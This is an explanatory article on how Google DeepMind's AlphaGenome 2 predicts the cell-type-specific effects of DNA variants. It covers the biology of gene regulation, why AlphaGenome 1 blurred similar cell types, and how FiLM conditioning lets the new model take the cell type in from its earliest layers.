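# AlphaGenome 2: predicting what DNA variants do in particular cell types

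## Why a DNA variant can matter in one cell type and not in another

AlphaGenome 2 is a neural network that predicts how human and mouse cells regulate their genes. Google DeepMind announced it on 11 November 2026. A user supplies a stretch of DNA a million letters long and names a tissue, cell type or cell state, and the model predicts what laboratory instruments would measure along that stretch in those cells. The user can then change a letter and run the model again to predict what the change does in those cells. A variant is any such difference from the reference genome, the standard sequence that geneticists compare others with. *AlphaGenome 2* (Gayoso, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) describes the model as a bridge between single-cell biology and human genetics. The aim is to find out which cells a variant acts in, and on which gene, when it raises the risk of a disease. The earlier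 model, AlphaGenome 1, made similar predictions but had trouble telling closely related cells apart.

### One genome, many kinds of cell

DNA is a long chain of four chemical letters, A, C, G and T. Each letter pairs with a partner on the opposite strand, so geneticists measure length in base pairs. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs, of which 2% code for proteins (Kohli and Avsec, 2026, *AlphaGenome Atlas*). The other 98% are non-coding. To make a protein, a cell first copies the gene into RNA, a step called transcription, and then uses the RNA as a template. Biologists usually measure a gene's activity, or expression, by the amount of RNA. A heart muscle cell and an immune cell carry the same DNA but switch on different genes, and much of the control over which genes are switched on works through non-coding DNA.

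Transcription begins at a promoter, a stretch of DNA at the start of a gene where the copying enzymes assemble. How often it begins depends heavily on enhancers, other non-coding stretches that can lie far from the gene and come close to its promoter when the DNA folds. In *An encyclopedia of human enhancer–gene regulatory interactions*, Gschwind, Mualim and colleagues (2026) used a predictive model to map these pairings across 1,458 samples from 369 cell types and tissues. About three quarters of the predicted pairs were less than 100,000 base pairs apart, although some enhancers act from millions of base pairs away. Genes had a mean of about six predicted enhancers and a median of three, and in any one sample the enhancers covered less than 1% of the genome. Many pairings appeared in only a few cell types. Pairings were more specific to cell type than enhancer or promoter activity alone,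 because one enhancer can serve different genes in different cells.

Enhancers and promoters work through transcription factors, proteins that attach to short, specific DNA sequences and raise or lower transcription nearby. Each cell type makes its own set of these proteins. The proteins also have to be able to reach the DNA. Cells wind their DNA around histone proteins to form chromatin, which is dense in some places and loose in others. Chromatin accessibility describes how loose it is. Two common methods of measuring it, DNase-seq and ATAC-seq, use enzymes that cut or tag exposed DNA.

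Cells also add chemical marks to histones and to the DNA itself. The histone marks differ between active and silent regions. DNA methylation is a mark on the DNA, mostly on a C that comes before a G, and a gene with a methylated promoter is usually silent. After a gene is copied into RNA, the cell splices the RNA by cutting out some pieces and joining the rest. Different cells can keep different pieces, so one gene can produce several proteins. A track is the set of values for any one of these measurements along a stretch of DNA in one tissue or cell type.

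Suppose that a single letter changes inside an enhancer, and a transcription factor can no longer attach there. In a cell that makes this factor and keeps the enhancer open, the target gene loses some of its drive. In a cell that lacks the factor, or keeps that region tightly wound, the factor never attached in the first place and the change has no effect. The gene may be busy in both cells, with other enhancers doing the work in the second. (A variant in coding DNA behaves differently, since an altered protein turns up wherever the cell makes that protein.)

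Gschwind and colleagues give the example of rs875741, a variant that probably causes differences in the amount of haemoglobin per red blood cell. Their model links the variant to the gene *CPEB4* in the progenitor cells from which blood develops, but not in B cells or T cells. *CPEB4* is active across many tissues, and other experiments have tied it to both fat storage and the maturing of red blood cells, so knowing the gene alone would not have been enough to identify the relevant cell type. The link is a prediction, but it is consistent with a blood trait.

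### Tissues, cell types and cell states

A tissue is a mixture of cell types. Blood contains T cells, B cells, monocytes and others, and lung tissue contains airway cells, vessel cells and resident immune cells. A cell's type is fairly lasting, whereas its state is a condition it can enter and leave. For example, a resting T cell circulates and rarely divides. When it meets the foreign fragment it recognizes, it becomes activated. Its gene activity changes within hours, and over the next days it divides and gains the ability to attack or direct other cells. It remains a T cell throughout, but different enhancers are open at different times.

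*Integrating Single‐Cell Transcriptome‐Wide Mendelian Randomization and Differentially Expressed Gene Analyses* describes a study in which Soskic and colleagues followed this process in CD4+ T cells from 119 healthy people. They measured gene activity in about 655,000 cells in total, at rest and at 16 hours, 40 hours and five days after stimulation. By comparing donors with different DNA, they could map genetic effects that changed during activation. A study of resting cells alone would miss a variant that affects gene activity only 16 hours after stimulation.

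Older methods could not detect most of these cell-type-specific effects. In a bulk measurement, researchers grind up a piece of tissue and measure the RNA of all its cells together, which gives an average. Suppose a tissue has 1,000 cells, each with 10 RNA copies of some gene, for a total of 10,000. If a variant doubles the gene's activity in a cell type that makes up 5% of the tissue, those 50 cells now hold 20 copies each, and the total rises to 10,500. The bulk measurement rises by only 5%, which ordinary differences between people can easily hide.

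More generally, if a cell type supplies a share *s* of the tissue's RNA from a gene, and a variant multiplies the gene's activity in that type by *f*, the tissue average changes by a fraction *s* × (*f* − 1). The dilution therefore depends directly on the cells' share of the RNA and only indirectly on their number. If only the rare cells used the gene, *s* would be 1 and the bulk measurement would show the full doubling. Effects in different cell types can also cancel. If the variant doubled activity in the 5% and halved it in another 10% of the cells, the tissue average would not change.

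Single-cell sequencing tags the RNA of each cell with its own label before reading it, and researchers then sort the cells into types by their patterns of gene activity. A single-cell form of ATAC-seq measures accessibility. Single-cell RNA measurements are noisy because the method catches only a fraction of the RNA in each cell, so many active genes read as zero. To reduce the noise, researchers often add up the measurements from all cells of one type. The result, called a pseudobulk, resembles a bulk measurement of a pure cell type, and its quality depends on how many cells of that type the sample contained.

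### From a disease association to a causal variant

Most of what geneticists know about common disease comes from genome-wide association studies (GWAS). A GWAS tests each of millions of variants for a statistical link with a disease or trait. With so many tests, some variants will appear linked by chance, so the usual threshold is a p-value below 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by roughly a million independent tests. Reaching that threshold takes very large samples. For example, *Single-Cell cis-Mendelian Randomization Reveals Cell-Specific Genetic Mechanisms Underlying Atopic Dermatitis* draws on an analysis of 864,982 people, of whom 60,653 had atopic dermatitis.

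More than 90% of the variants that GWAS find lie in non-coding DNA, according to *SC-VAR*, but about 98% of the genome is non-coding, so variants scattered at random would land there even more often. Random scatter would not, however, concentrate variants in the DNA that is active in particular cell types. Gschwind and colleagues found that the likely causal variants for the haemoglobin trait were 16 times as common in the enhancers of blood progenitors as control variants were. *Functional Genetics to Understand the Etiology of Autoimmunity* reports that risk variants for rheumatoid arthritis concentrate in DNA that is active in CD4+ T cells. Natural selection is a plausible reason for this pattern. A variant that breaks a protein does damage wherever the body uses that protein, so selection tends to keep it rare. A variant that turns a gene up or down in only a few kinds of cell can do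 little enough harm to become common, and GWAS are best at finding common variants.

However, a GWAS result usually points to a region rather than a single letter. People inherit their chromosomes in long pieces, so neighbouring variants tend to be inherited together (linkage disequilibrium). If variant A weakens an enhancer and variant B, 5,000 letters away, does nothing, but almost everyone who carries A also carries B, then both show the same association with the disease. For autoimmune disease, *An overview on Sjögren’s syndrome and systemic lupus erythematosus’ genetics* describes the typical result as a region with tens to hundreds of statistically indistinguishable variants.

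Fine-mapping aims to narrow such a group down. It uses the strength of each variant's association and the correlations between variants to assign each variant a probability of being causal. The variants that together hold most of the probability form a credible set. The probability for rs875741 is 0.50, which is high for the field but still leaves an even chance that the variant is not causal. If two variants always occur together in a population, adding more participants from that population cannot show which one is causal. Data from a population where they sometimes occur separately can help, as can evidence about what each variant does in a cell.

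The simplest evidence of that second kind is a map of regulatory DNA in the cells that a disease is thought to involve. *Deciphering cis-regulatory elements using REgulamentary* compared 17,571 variants for stroke (the top GWAS results and variants in close linkage disequilibrium with them) with such a map for cells from the lining of blood vessels. Only 293 fell in enhancers, promoters or sites for CTCF, a protein that helps to fold DNA. But an enhancer is hundreds of letters long, and most single-letter changes inside it may do nothing, so a variant that falls in one of these regions is still only a candidate.

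Another kind of evidence ties the variant to a gene. An expression quantitative trait locus, or eQTL, is a place in the genome where a variant is associated with a gene's activity. *Lessons From Transcriptome Analysis of Autoimmune Diseases* sets out the usual calculation, a linear regression across donors:

expression = *a* + *b* × *g* + noise

Here *g* is the number of copies of the variant that a donor carries (0, 1 or 2), and *b* is the change in the gene's activity per copy. The sign of *b* shows whether the variant raises or lowers the gene's activity. Anyone designing a drug would want to know this, and a GWAS cannot show it.

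With single-cell data, researchers can run the regression separately in each cell type. The OneK1K study did so with 1.27 million blood cells from 982 people. It found 26,597 eQTLs close to the genes they affect, across 14 immune cell types, and *eQTL Studies* reports that most had effects specific to a cell type. A more recent atlas covers 428 Chinese adults and 73 kinds of immune cell. *Charting immune variation through genetics and single-cell genomics* (Powell, 2026) discusses one of its results. Earlier work on whole blood had found a variant that affects *PADI2*, a gene involved in rheumatoid arthritis, but could not show which cells were responsible. The atlas traced the effect almost entirely to one class of monocytes, although related cells also use the gene.

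In the same atlas, nearly 29% of the genes with an eQTL had one in only one cell type. Some of that 29% is probably an artefact of sample size, because a study can detect an effect in an abundant cell type and miss the same effect in a rare one for lack of data, making the eQTL look specific. Powell notes that the power to discover effects drops in rarer cells, and *eQTL Studies* describes an experiment in which the number of cell-type-specific eQTLs rose with the abundance of the cell type. The *PADI2* case is stronger because the whole-blood signal was already known and the atlas was needed only to find its source.

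In the experiment that tied eQTLs to abundance, researchers exposed blood cells from 120 people to three pathogens and measured the cells before exposure and 3 and 24 hours after. The genetic effects differed between pathogens, and eQTLs from the stimulated cells overlapped most with GWAS results. For immune disease, then, the informative cell state may be one that a healthy donor's blood cells enter only when stimulated.

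### What laboratory methods leave out

Large single-cell atlases already record the gene activity of many millions of cells across the body. But as Gayoso, Mottram and colleagues explain in *AlphaGenome 2 predicts regulatory activity and variant effects across cell states*, these atlases seldom include enough donors for genetic studies. Every cell from one person carries essentially the same inherited variants, so a million cells from ten people provide only ten genomes to compare.

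Studies designed to find eQTLs recruit more people, but single-cell work is expensive. OneK1K has 982 donors, compared with 31,684 in the largest collection for bulk whole blood. Small samples are most limiting for rare variants. If one chromosome in a thousand carries a variant, 982 people will have about two copies of it between them, too few for a regression to estimate its effect well. The bulk collection would have about 63 copies, but bulk data don't show which cell type a variant acts in. TenK10K, a newer single-cell cohort, is larger, but Gayoso and colleagues point out that even at its scale, linkage disequilibrium makes it hard to tell causal variants from their neighbours.

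Access to tissue also limits eQTL studies. Researchers can easily draw blood from healthy volunteers but can't easily collect living brain or heart muscle, and some of the relevant cells exist only before birth. *Multiomics and deep learning dissect regulatory syntax in human development* describes an asthma variant, rs113892147, in DNA that is accessible in the lung macrophages (a kind of immune cell) of fetuses but not of adults. A deep-learning model predicted that the variant reduces accessibility in the fetal cells. If that is right, an eQTL study of adult lungs could miss the effect no matter how many people it included.

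Experiments that deliberately change DNA avoid linkage disequilibrium, since the experimenter decides which letter differs. In a massively parallel reporter assay, researchers build thousands of short DNA sequences with and without the variants, attach each to a reporter gene whose output they can count, and put them into cells. The method is fast, but it usually removes the sequence from its own chromatin, its neighbouring enhancers and its normal distance from the promoter. The assay may therefore miss the effect of a variant that depends on any of these, or show an effect for a variant in DNA that is normally inaccessible in the cell.

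Editing the genome in place with CRISPR tools keeps the DNA in its natural setting, but far fewer sequences have been tested this way. Gschwind and colleagues gathered the CRISPR experiments that had tested whether a given stretch of DNA controls a given gene in K562, a leukaemia cell line that grows well in the laboratory. Of the 10,356 pairs tested, 471 showed a clear drop in the gene's activity. Their model's map of the genome contains more than 92 million predicted pairings, so direct tests cover only a tiny fraction of it, and nearly all were done in cells that are convenient to work with rather than relevant to a particular disease. Most of the experiments also silenced a whole enhancer, which is a much larger change than altering one of its letters.

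AlphaGenome 2 is a sequence-to-function model, which means it learns to predict laboratory measurements of gene regulation from DNA sequence. Training such a model does not require hundreds of donors, because a single genome contains many promoters and enhancers with different sequences, and the model can learn which sequences are associated with activity in which cells. Once trained, it can evaluate one variant at a time with all the neighbouring letters held fixed, so linkage disequilibrium does not affect the comparison, and a variant found in one family is as easy to examine as one found in half the population. However, a model that has learned from differences between places in the genome may still mispredict the effect of changing a single letter at one place. Researchers therefore still test these models against eQTLs and CRISPR experiments, even though both have gaps.

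## The first AlphaGenome and why it blurred similar cells

AlphaGenome 1 is also a sequence-to-function model, and AlphaGenome 2 keeps much of its design. The first model takes a stretch of DNA and a species label, human or mouse, and outputs a set of tracks. Training adjusts the model until these tracks resemble those measured in laboratories. Google DeepMind began the project in 2019, according to The New York Times (2026). *AlphaGenome* (Avsec and Latysheva, 2025) announced the model in June 2025, and *Advancing regulatory variant effect prediction with AlphaGenome* (Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, 2026) gave the full account in *Nature* the following January.

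Earlier models could not both read long stretches of DNA and make a prediction for every letter. SpliceAI, which predicts splicing, and BPNet, which predicts where transcription factors attach, give a value for every letter but read 10,000 letters or fewer, so a distant enhancer cannot affect their output. Enformer, from 2021, reads about 200,000 letters, and its successor Borzoi about 500,000. To limit computation, both average their output over bins, 128 letters wide in Enformer and 32 in Borzoi. A splice site is a boundary between two letters, so even a 32-letter bin is too coarse to locate it. Enformer and Borzoi are also multitask models, meaning that one network predicts many kinds of measurement, but specialised models could still outperform them at single tasks such as splicing.

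### One prediction, step by step

AlphaGenome 1 reads 1,048,576 (2²⁰) DNA letters at a time. One-hot encoding represents each letter as four numbers: A is (1, 0, 0, 0), C is (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. The input is therefore a table with about a million rows and four columns. *AlphaGenome*, the preprint of the same work by Avsec, Latysheva and colleagues, gives the size of each layer that follows.

The first part of the network is a convolutional encoder. A convolution slides a small set of weights along the DNA and produces a high number wherever the letters match a pattern. The first convolution covers 15 letters at a time, enough to span a typical site where a transcription factor attaches. It has 768 sets of weights, so each position carries 768 numbers instead of four. The encoder then halves the length of the sequence by keeping the larger value from each pair of neighbours, detects patterns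 among the patterns already found, and halves the length again. After seven halvings, 8,192 positions are left, each covering 128 letters of DNA, with 1,536 numbers for each position.

The transformer blocks come next. They compare every position with every other one, so an enhancer can change how the network represents a promoter hundreds of thousands of letters away. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the sequence length. The encoder makes this step practical by shortening the sequence to 8,192 positions, which form about 67 million pairs, whereas the original million letters would form about 1.1 trillion.

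A decoder then restores the sequence to full length by doubling the number of positions seven times. Doubling alone would give a blurred result because the halvings lose detail, so the encoder stores a copy of its work before each halving, and the decoder adds each copy back when it reaches the same length. The design is called a U-Net because a diagram of it shows the data going down one side to a short sequence and up the other. It comes from medical image analysis, where a program likewise needs both the whole picture and the exact edge of a cell. The decoder produces a list of numbers for each DNA letter, reflecting both its immediate neighbours and distant DNA. A side branch represents pairs of 2,048-letter regions and predicts how often they touch when the DNA folds.

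Training on a million letters at full resolution needs more memory than one chip has. DeepMind split each sequence into pieces of about 131,000 letters across eight connected chips, which exchanged information in the transformer blocks. This split and the U-Net shape let AlphaGenome 1 take a long input and make predictions at single-letter resolution.

The final stage consists of output heads, one for each kind of measurement. For most tracks, a head does nothing more than take a weighted sum. In simplified form:

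prediction for track *k* at position *i* = **w**ₖ · **h**ᵢ + *b*ₖ

Here **h**ᵢ is the list of numbers at position *i*, which all tracks share, and **w**ₖ and *b*ₖ are the weights and constant specific to track *k*. Splice junctions, the joins between retained pieces of RNA, need a separate calculation that pairs splice sites. The model has about 450 million adjustable numbers, only 12% of them in the output stage.

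One pass through the network yields all 5,930 human tracks or all 1,128 mouse tracks, whether or not the user wants them:

| Measurement | Human tracks | Mouse tracks | Letters per output value |
|---|---|---|---|
| RNA along genes (RNA-seq) | 667 | 173 | 1 |
| Start of transcription (CAGE) | 546 | 188 | 1 |
| Start of transcription (PRO-cap) | 12 | 0 | 1 |
| Accessibility (DNase-seq) | 305 | 67 | 1 |
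| Accessibility (ATAC-seq) | 167 | 18 | 1 |
| Splice sites | 4 | 4 | 1 |
| Splice site usage | 734 | 180 | 1 |
| Splice junctions | 734 | 180 | 1 |
| Histone marks | 1,116 | 183 | 128 |
| Transcription factor binding | 1,617 | 127 | 128 |
| Contacts between regions | 28 | 8 | 2,048 |

### Teachers and a student

The measurements came from public collections, mainly ENCODE, which catalogues regulatory DNA, and GTEx, which measured gene activity in tissues from several hundred donors. Every measurement was paired with the reference genome, so the training data did not include the donors' own variants.

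DeepMind trained two sets of models on these data. For one set, it held back a quarter of the genome to validate and test whether the models could predict tracks for DNA they had never seen. The other set trained on the whole genome and became "teachers" for the model that researchers now use.

That model is a "student", trained by a procedure called distillation. It has the same architecture as its teachers but learns from their predictions instead of laboratory data. Nobody has measured what a million letters of DNA would do with random mutations scattered through them, but a teacher can make a prediction for any sequence. DeepMind therefore mutated the input at random and trained the student to reproduce the teachers' output. Different teachers make different mistakes, and a student that learns from many teachers tends towards their average prediction, in which some of the mistakes cancel.

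Avsec and colleagues tested how much this helped. A student of 64 teachers did as well as the averaged predictions of four separately trained models, and better on some tasks. When they left out the random mutations, the student's score for predicting whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity fell by 0.06, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Other scores fell by 0.01 to 0.015. The student also replaces an ensemble's several runs with one, and it scores a variant in less than a second on one modern graphics processor.

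They also varied the resolution and the length of the input. Training at single-letter resolution improved predictions of splicing and accessibility, but made little difference to variant scores that add up the signal over a whole gene. Input length affected a wider range of predictions. Models trained on inputs of 32,000 letters or fewer did worse even when the researchers later gave them the full million. A million letters can span 465 of the 471 enhancer–gene pairs confirmed by CRISPR experiments.

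### Published results

DeepMind compared AlphaGenome 1 with the strongest outside model available for each task. On DNA left out of its training, AlphaGenome 1 predicted tracks better in 22 of 24 comparisons. It matched or outperformed the best outside model in 25 of 26 comparisons on the effects of variants. The exception was a laboratory test of variants that disrupt splicing, in which Pangolin, a specialised splicing model, scored 0.54 and AlphaGenome 1 scored 0.51.

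AlphaGenome 1's clearest gain was in predicting whether a variant raises or lowers a gene's activity. On eQTLs from GTEx, it scored 0.80, compared with 0.75 for Borzoi. The difference is larger in practice. If a researcher accepts only predictions strong enough to have the right direction nine times in ten, AlphaGenome 1 covers 41% of these eQTLs and Borzoi covers 19%.

It was much worse at predicting the size of an effect. Across 17,675 combinations of variant, gene and tissue, the rank correlation between predicted and measured effects was 0.50, but it fell to 0.10 when the researchers ignored the signs and compared only the sizes. Most of the agreement therefore came from getting the direction right, and a typical prediction is a poor guide to whether a variant's effect is large or small. For variants with predicted effects beyond the 99th percentile of common variants, the correlation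 with signs included was 0.73.

Picking out the causal variant was also hard. AlphaGenome 1 did about as well as Borzoi at separating likely causal eQTLs from other variants at similar distances from the gene. It outperformed Borzoi, 0.75 to 0.71, only after the researchers trained an additional classifier on its scores from several kinds of measurement. Accuracy fell with distance from the gene, and the model still underestimated the influence of very distant enhancers.

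The same paper applied the model to 18,537 credible sets from GWAS, the groups of variants that fine-mapping leaves as candidates. At a threshold that gave 80% accuracy on eQTLs, the model assigned a direction of effect to at least one variant in 49% of the sets. That variant may not be the causal one, however, and weighting each variant by its probability of being causal lowered the share to 11%. The model and a standard comparison of GWAS and eQTL data resolved largely different sets, so the two methods complement each other.

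### The *TAL1* mutations in leukaemia

The paper's best worked example is about T-cell acute lymphoblastic leukaemia, a cancer of developing T cells. In some patients, non-coding mutations in the cancer cells switch on *TAL1*, a gene that can drive the disease. One group of these mutations lies before the gene, a single-letter change lies inside it, and another group lies beyond its far end.

One mutation replaces the letter C with ACG, about 7,500 letters from *TAL1*. The researchers wanted predictions for the cell type in which the leukaemia begins, but the model had no tracks for it. They used the closest match in its catalogue, a blood cell precursor called the CD34+ common myeloid progenitor.

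In these cells, the model predicted that the mutation would raise two histone marks typical of active enhancers at the mutated site. It also predicted that two marks of silent DNA would fall near the start of *TAL1*, that a mark of transcription would rise along the body of the gene, and that *TAL1* RNA would increase. These predictions fit the finding from earlier experiments that the mutation creates a new enhancer that switches on the gene.

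To find out which letters were responsible, the team used in silico mutagenesis, changing each letter in turn on the computer and recording how the prediction changed. In the normal sequence, no change within 40 letters of the site had a predicted effect on *TAL1*, but in the mutated sequence, changes to one short stretch had a large predicted effect. That stretch matched the binding pattern of MYB, a transcription factor that is active in developing blood cells. The insertion had completed a MYB site in DNA that previously had no effect on *TAL1*, which also agreed with the experiments. A second stretch, which resembled the site of another family of factors, affected the prediction only in the mutated sequence, and its role is unknown.

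The team then compared the known cancer mutations with control insertions of the same length but with shuffled letters. The cancer mutations had larger predicted effects on *TAL1*, and the difference was greatest in tracks from the thymus (where T cells mature) and blood progenitors.

This is good evidence that the model can connect a change in sequence to a plausible chain of events, but the case is favourable because the mutations have large effects and their mechanism was already known. Most GWAS variants have small effects and unknown mechanisms. The tissue result shows that the model can distinguish blood-forming tissue from unrelated tissue, which is easier than distinguishing one stage of T-cell development from the next. No contact map existed for these progenitors, so the researchers had to average that part of the prediction over other tissues.

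### Why related cells looked alike

Robert Goldstone, head of genomics at the Francis Crick Institute in London, called AlphaGenome 1 "a major milestone in the field of genomic AI" in Science Media Centre Spain's *AlphaGenome, an AI tool from Google, predicts the impact of variations*. James Lee, who studies the genetics of immune disease at the same institute, told *Nature* in November 2026 that the first model had been of little use to his laboratory. Both can be right, since a model can predict gene regulation well in general and still fail to separate the cells a particular laboratory studies. Avsec and colleagues had themselves listed tissue-specific patterns and condition-specific variant effects among the things that remained hard to predict. *Predicting non-coding variant effects with AlphaGenome* (Murphy, Nagai and Koo, 2026) also lists the model's dependence on the cellular contexts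 in its training data as an important limitation.

High overall accuracy can hide this problem. Suppose three genes have activities of 1,000, 100 and 10 in one kind of T cell, and 900, 130 and 8 in another. If a model predicts 950, 115 and 9 for both, its predictions correlate almost perfectly with the activities in each cell type, yet it predicts no difference between them. Most variation in gene activity is between genes, so a model can score highly by learning only that. Avsec and colleagues therefore also measured how well the model predicted a gene's departures from its usual activity. On this measure, AlphaGenome 1 improved on Borzoi by 14.7%, but it still predicted these departures clearly less well than overall activity.

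Training works much like the score. It reduces the total error over thousands of tracks, and in the example above, predicting the average already removes most of that error. The remaining error is small and partly noise, so learning to separate the two cells would reduce the total only a little.

The architecture makes similar cells harder to tell apart. AlphaGenome 1 computes **h**ᵢ, the shared description of each position, before cell type enters the calculation. Only the weights **w**ₖ in the last step differ between cells. If a variant changes the shared description by Δ**h**, its predicted effect is **w**_A · Δ**h** in cell A and **w**_B · Δ**h** in cell B. Related cells have similar tracks, so they get similar weights. The model therefore predicts nearly the same effect in two related cells, even when the variant acts in only one of them.

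A weighted sum is also a crude way to express what makes a cell distinctive. For example, a site may matter only when a second site lies beside it, and only in activated T cells. The last step only adds up features, so it can't detect that combination. The shared layers have to detect the pair and record it as a separate feature, which the weights for activated T cells can then use. They have to do this for every such rule in every cell type, and the same layers serve 5,930 human outputs, of which 46% are tracks of histone marks and transcription factor binding. Models trained on all kinds of measurement generally did better than models trained on one, presumably because many rules of gene regulation are common to all cells, but sharing layers favours those common rules over rare ones.

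The training data further blurred the differences between cell types. AlphaGenome 1 learned only from bulk measurements, many of them from whole tissues or from cell lines that grow easily in a dish. A whole-tissue track averages over cell types, so even a perfect model of it would understate a variant's effect in a rare cell type. DeepMind also averaged all the experiments that shared a tissue or cell-type label. For RNA measurements from ENCODE, it kept only untreated samples so that the tracks would describe cells in their ordinary condition. This is a sensible way to get clean data, but it excludes the stimulated immune cells in which some disease variants have their effect.

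Gayoso and colleagues changed both the architecture and the training data when they built AlphaGenome 2, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to the first model's blurring. The new model takes the cell type into account from its earliest layers and trains on single-cell data as well, and they credit the two changes together for its sharper predictions. They note that other groups had already trained models on single cells, or given models the cell type as an input, but that neither step alone had shown a substantial improvement over Borzoi or AlphaGenome 1.

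Cell types outside the catalogue were a separate problem, because each track has its own weights and a cell type that was not in the training data has none. A laboratory that had just profiled a rare cell type from patients could use the nearest available track, as in the *TAL1* example, or fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning means adding new outputs and continuing the training on the laboratory's own measurements, sometimes adjusting the shared layers as well. It takes computing power and some expertise, and the laboratory would have to repeat it for each new dataset. It adds tracks only for what the laboratory measured, so fine-tuning on RNA from the new cell type does not provide an accessibility track for it. If the laboratory trains only the new outputs, they depend on the existing shared description and cannot use any distinguishing features of the cell type that the description lacks.

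## How AlphaGenome 2 is told which cell to predict for

AlphaGenome 2 takes the cell type as an input alongside the DNA, which machine-learning researchers call conditioning. The condition is the tissue, cell line, cell type or cell state that the user chooses. It affects how the network processes the DNA, starting in the earliest layers, whereas AlphaGenome 1 used the cell type only at the last step.

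### One condition at a time

AlphaGenome 1 is a multitask model, so it computes all its tracks in parallel. For example, one call in Google DeepMind's *Quick start* tutorial for the model scores a variant on chromosome 22 and returns a separate effect for each of 37 genes in each of 667 RNA tracks. The tracks include ones for T cells, bone-forming cells, neural stem cells and kidney tissue.

AlphaGenome 2 makes predictions for one condition per call. According to Google DeepMind's *FAQs*, researchers can compare conditions by passing a list of them to the software, which pairs each one with a sequence. Gayoso and colleagues argue that the first model's parallel design was efficient but spread its capacity thinly. The conditional model can use all its layers for one cell type in each run.

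Unlike fine-tuning, conditioning does not change the network's weights. To predict for a neuron instead of a macrophage, the user changes one input and runs the same network again.

### From a cell type to a list of numbers

Most users will pick a reference condition from the model's catalogue. Each entry has an identifier from a standard vocabulary, or ontology. For example, UBERON:0002048 stands for the lung and CL:0000084 stands for the T cell. Some identifiers join two codes, one for a tissue and one for a cell type within it.

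The model stores an embedding of 256 numbers for every reference condition, so choosing a condition amounts to looking up a row in a table. Nobody writes these numbers by hand. Training adjusts them together with the rest of the network, and each row comes to hold whatever helps to predict the measurements from that condition. All the measurements from one condition share a row, so RNA data and accessibility data from T cells both shape the T-cell embedding. (For cells outside the catalogue, a separate network called the cell encoder can produce an embedding from a user's own single-cell data.)

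AlphaGenome 2 then adds a second embedding for the species, human or mouse. The result is the condition vector, **c**, which only changes how the network processes the DNA letters. It contains no DNA sequence or map of the cell's enhancers, so the network still has to find the enhancers in the DNA.

### Scaling and shifting the channels

The condition vector acts through feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM. Perez, Strub and colleagues (2017) developed this method in *FiLM* to answer questions about pictures, such as how many purple cylinders a scene contains. One network processed the question, and its output changed which visual features a second network emphasised when processing the picture. In AlphaGenome 2, the DNA replaces the picture and the cell type replaces the question.

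A channel is one place in the list of numbers that the network computes for each position along the DNA. One channel might have high values wherever the DNA matches the binding pattern of a certain transcription factor. A FiLM layer computes a scale and an offset for every channel and applies them to the channel's value *x*:

output = scale × *x* + offset

Gayoso and colleagues give the calculation in code. The layer first adjusts the condition vector with a learned multiplication and a learned addition, then passes it through a function called GELU, which leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and pushes large negative numbers to nearly zero. If **c′** is the result, then

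scale = tanh(W**c′** + **b**)

offset = V**c′** + **d**

Here W and V are tables of weights, and **b** and **d** are lists of constants. The function tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. Each FiLM layer learns its own weights and constants, so one condition vector can produce different scales at different depths of the network.

At the start of training, the numbers in W and V are tiny, around 10⁻⁸, so the terms containing **c′** are close to zero in every condition. Every constant in **b** starts at 1 and every constant in **d** at 0, so every channel has a scale of tanh(1), or about 0.76, and an offset of 0. The network therefore starts by treating all cell types the same, and learns to treat them differently only where that reduces the error. If **b** started at 0 instead, every scale would be tanh(0) = 0, and the layer would initially block all information about the DNA.

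Suppose, as an invented example, that one channel responds to binding sites for PU.1, a transcription factor that macrophages make and neurons do not. At a certain enhancer the channel has a value of 2.0. A variant damages the site and lowers the value to 0.5. After training, the FiLM layer might treat the channel like this:

| | W**c′** + **b** | Scale | Offset | Output, site intact | Output, site damaged | Change |
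|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of training, any cell | 1.0 | 0.76 | 0.0 | 1.52 | 0.38 | −1.14 |
| Macrophage | 2.0 | 0.96 | 0.3 | 2.23 | 0.78 | −1.45 |
| Neuron | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.2 | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.15 |

The same damage to the DNA changes the output almost ten times as much in the macrophage as in the neuron. Because tanh never exceeds 1, the layer amplifies the macrophage's signal only relative to the starting scale of 0.76. Later layers can compensate with larger weights, so a channel's scale matters only relative to those of other channels and other cell types. Real channels are unlikely to correspond so neatly to single transcription factors.

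The offset does not affect the last column because it is the same before and after the damage, but it can affect the next step of the network. Suppose another channel counts how many of two neighbouring binding sites are present, with a scale of 0.9 in all T cells. In activated T cells the offset is −1.2, so one site gives −0.3 and two sites give 0.6. In resting T cells the offset is −2.0, so even two sites give only −0.2. If the next step sets negative numbers to zero, as is common in neural networks, the result is above zero only when both sites are present and the cell is activated. The final weighted sum in AlphaGenome 1 could not express such a rule.

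A scale can also be negative, which reverses a channel. That might suit a protein that raises transcription in one cell type and lowers it in another. In the picture network that Perez and colleagues trained, 36% of the scales were negative, and many others were close to zero, which switched their channels off. The network's accuracy depended mostly on the scales. Replacing them with their averages lowered accuracy by 65%, while doing the same to the offsets lowered it by 1%.

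Their scales had no limits and ranged from −15 to 19. When they limited the scales with tanh, as AlphaGenome 2 does, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 96.3%. This loss is small and was measured on a different task. It may be worth accepting in a deeper network, where limits on the scales help keep the numbers from growing out of control during training.

FiLM also needs few values. A layer with 768 channels needs only 768 scales and 768 offsets, whether the DNA is a thousand or a million letters long, because each pair applies to the whole sequence. The layer therefore cannot boost one enhancer based on its position. Changing a channel still has local effects, because the channel is strong at some positions and weak at others. Perez and colleagues saw the same thing in pictures. Their network relied mainly on features near the objects that mattered for the question, although FiLM applied the same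 scales and offsets to every part of the picture.

The FiLM paper also tested whether the network could handle combinations missing from its training, such as cyan cubes. The network counted cyan cubes correctly when given the scales and offsets for a question about cyan spheres, plus those for brown cubes, minus those for brown spheres. On the questions where this arithmetic was possible, it raised accuracy from 71.5% to 80.7%. Networks with FiLM can thus sometimes give sensible results for a condition they never trained on. AlphaGenome 2 relies on a similar ability when it receives an embedding from the cell encoder, although cell states may not combine as neatly as colours and shapes.

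### Why the condition enters early

AlphaGenome 2 keeps the U-shaped layout of the first model and adds FiLM layers to every convolution block of the encoder and decoder and to every transformer block. Each FiLM layer comes directly after normalisation, which rescales the channels to a standard size.

Gayoso and colleagues tested this arrangement by training versions with the condition in only some parts of the network. Conditioning only the output layers or the decoder barely improved on a multitask model without conditioning. Most of the gain came from conditioning the transformer and the encoder, so the network has to receive the cell type before it has finished processing the DNA.

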